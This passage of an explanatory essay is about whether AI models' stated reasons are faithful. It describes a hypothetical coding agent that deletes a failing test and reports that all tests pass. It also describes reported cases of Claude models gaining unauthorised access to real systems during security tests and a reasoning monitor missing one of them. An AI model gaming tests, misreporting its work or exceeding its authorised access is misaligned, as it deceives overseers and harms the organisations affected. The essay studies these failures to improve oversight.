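The engineer could ask the agent why it deleted the test. Suppose it replies that the test checked a function the program no longer has. This explanation is clear and plausible, but it could be wrong in two ways. The function may still exist, which she can check by reading the program. Or the function may be gone, but the agent may have deleted the test for another reason. The explanation would then be true of the program but unfaithful to the process that led to the deletion. Claude's account of carrying the 1 when it added 36 and 59 was unfaithful in the same way.

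To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers can change something it doesn't mention and see whether the answer changes. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave language models worked examples in which the right choice was always (A). This made the models more likely to choose (A) on new questions, but their written reasoning gave other reasons and left out the pattern. If the pattern changes a model's answer on 30 questions and the model mentions it in only 6, then in the other 24, or 80 percent, the explanation omits something that changed the answer, however sensible it sounds.

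Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. The model reads this text as it continues, so the reasoning can affect what follows, which makes it more informative than an explanation written afterwards. But the answer can still depart from the reasoning. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it reasoned that this was correct, answered "No", and then apologised and said the equation was true. They attribute the error to a strong tendency to say "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. Arcuschin and colleagues documented similar reversals in several companies' assistants in 2025.

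The Haiku case is easy to notice because the reasoning and the answer contradict each other. A bias that affected both would leave no such contradiction. Chalmers adds that written reasoning is probably very incomplete, so it could leave out the attitude that mattered most even if every sentence were accurate. The engineer could check the coding agent's explanation by restoring the function it claimed was missing and rerunning the job several times. If the agent deleted the test just as often, the missing function was probably not its reason.

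### What an agent writes and what it believes

Anthropic had to correct an inference of this kind. In July 2026, the company reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left them online. The company said that in most cases the models acted "while holding a false belief about whether the environment was real", according to Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations*.

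The claim that the models believed the internet was a simulation was based mainly on their written reasoning, which kept calling it one. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew the claim, saying the company should not have made such strong statements about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed.

The later assessment compared the written reasoning with other evidence. In the case that worried the company most, researchers restarted the model, Claude Mythos 5, from points in the record and edited its input.

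| What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|
| Made it clearer that the systems were real | The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions didn't change meaningfully |
| Gave unambiguous evidence that the systems were real | The model stopped |
| Showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence by itself | They were much more likely to take it as a sign of a real system |
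| Asked about possible harm, and said that no outside observer would see the answers | The model admitted possible harm more readily |
| Examined the activations | Weak signs that some statements didn't match the internal state or were more confident than it |

The first result suggests that the model's stated belief in a simulation was not what allowed it to continue. The second complicates this, because an agent that ignored whether the systems were real would not have stopped. The model might have been concealing a suspicion, interpreting each sign in whatever way let it carry on, or switching between incompatible assessments. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to "biased reasoning" and a willingness to risk harm to finish the task.

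Written reasoning was a better guide in another of the incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so its stated assumption did influence its behaviour. Written reasoning is therefore still useful despite Anthropic's correction, because it provides a hypothesis about the cause that researchers can test by changing the stated reason.

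The difference also matters for monitoring. Anthropic ran a new monitor, which reads models' reasoning, on the Mythos 5 record. It missed the incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. A monitor that looked only at the model's actions might also have missed the incident, but not because of the model's reasoning.

"Biased reasoning" is also a human psychological term, so the three readings apply to it as they do to "deceptive". The term fits the record, since the model repeatedly explained away evidence that fresh copies of it read correctly. It also has some predictive value. In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, while two newer models were willing in roughly 30 percent. However, the exercise really was a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious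 about what it implies for real systems. Only the weak evidence from the activations supports the term as a description of the internal cause. Anthropic was also judging its own product, and has agreed to an independent investigation by the research organisation METR.

### Rules, tests and rights in human concepts

Companies and governments write rules for AI systems in human concepts, assuming the systems can apply those concepts. Cappelen and Dever give the example of science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by inaction, allow one to come to harm. Nobody can give this instruction to a system that has no concept of injury or harm. Cappelen and Dever suggest looking for one of the system's own concepts that could serve the same purpose, by checking whether facts about human flourishing determine what the concept applies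 to.

A close substitute could still fail in important cases. Suppose the company orders its coding agent never to deceive users, and the agent's nearest concept is "stating something false". The agent will avoid false statements, and the two concepts will agree on most reports. But the misleading report "All tests pass" is true, so the agent would count it as following the rule. The company would discover the difference only by testing cases in which a true statement misleads.

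Rane and colleagues argue that developers must align a system's concepts with ours before they can align its values. For example, a child who thinks that a taller glass always holds more may want to share juice fairly and still divide it unfairly. They also cite a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian crossing the road away from a crosswalk. They attribute the death to the car having no concept of people crossing there. No instruction to protect pedestrians would have helped if the system didn't classify her as one.

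Sharing human concepts doesn't ensure that a system will act on them, just as a good liar understands honesty but still lies. The concepts also don't have to match completely. People disagree about the limits of "harm" but live under the same laws, partly because courts settle the disputed cases. For a particular rule, developers need the system to agree with people on the clear cases and to ask about the others.

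Safety tests also depend on human categories. Pierucci and colleagues note that monitors look for things people can specify, such as deception, manipulation and power seeking. A model could behave dangerously because of a distinction that fits none of these categories. Testers can reduce this risk by recording outcomes, such as deleted files or unauthorised access, whatever caused them. But they still have to decide which outcomes to record, and they may discover the problem only after the damage is done.

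Laws on explanation go further by requiring somebody to put the reasons for a decision into words. Cappelen and Dever read European data protection law as giving people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions about them. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), they point out that when we rely on such decisions, we assume that AI systems can track features we care about, such as creditworthiness.

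Suppose a bank's neural network refuses a woman a loan. The bank could tell her that her income was too low, which she would understand, but that might not be why the network refused her. Or it could send her the network's weights, which are accurate but wouldn't help her understand the decision. If the network relied on a combination of facts that nobody can name, the bank might be unable to explain the decision both faithfully and completely in ordinary language.

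The lender could still rerun the network with altered figures and tell the applicant, for instance, that it would have approved her loan if her debts had been 3,000 euros lower. She could check this and act on it. But she wouldn't learn why the network treats that amount as decisive, or whether its reason is fair. If the law is meant to let people challenge the reason itself, lawmakers may have to restrict some decisions to systems whose reasons people can state.

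### Two opposite errors

The engineer would be anthropomorphising the agent if she assumed it had a human-like intention just because the word "deceptive" fitted what it did. It would be anthropocentric to withhold the word unless the agent worked as a human deceiver does. She might then dismiss the switch from Alice to Bob as harmless because nobody lied, although users would still end up with false beliefs.

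Which error is worse depends on the decision she has to make. To decide whether the agent may work without supervision, she mainly needs to know how often it misleads people and in what circumstances. Knowing whether it has a human-like intention would add little. To fix the agent, however, she needs to know why it misleads people. If it is writing routine summaries, a rule that it must list every test it removes may be enough, but if it has the goal of hiding failures, the same rule may lead it to weaken the tests instead of deleting them.

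Her log should therefore separate what she observed from what she inferred, and identify the agent's own explanation as something it wrote. With the figures imagined above, an entry might read as follows:

- Behaviour: The agent deleted a failing test and reported that all tests passed. The report would mislead a reader.
- Prediction: It did this in 40 of 100 further jobs, but in only 5 of 100 when the manager had said she would compare the tests with the original list. Routine summaries don't explain the difference. A learned rule about checking might.
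- Stated reason: It wrote that the test was for a function the program no longer had. When we restored the function, it deleted the test just as often.
- Cause: Unknown. Nobody has examined the activations or tested whether the agent represents what the manager will believe.

She can still put "deceptive" at the top of the entry, since a manager in a hurry needs a word and this one gives the right warning. If researchers later find that the agent sorts its reports by some distinction that only partly overlaps with deception, they can correct the heading and keep the observations.
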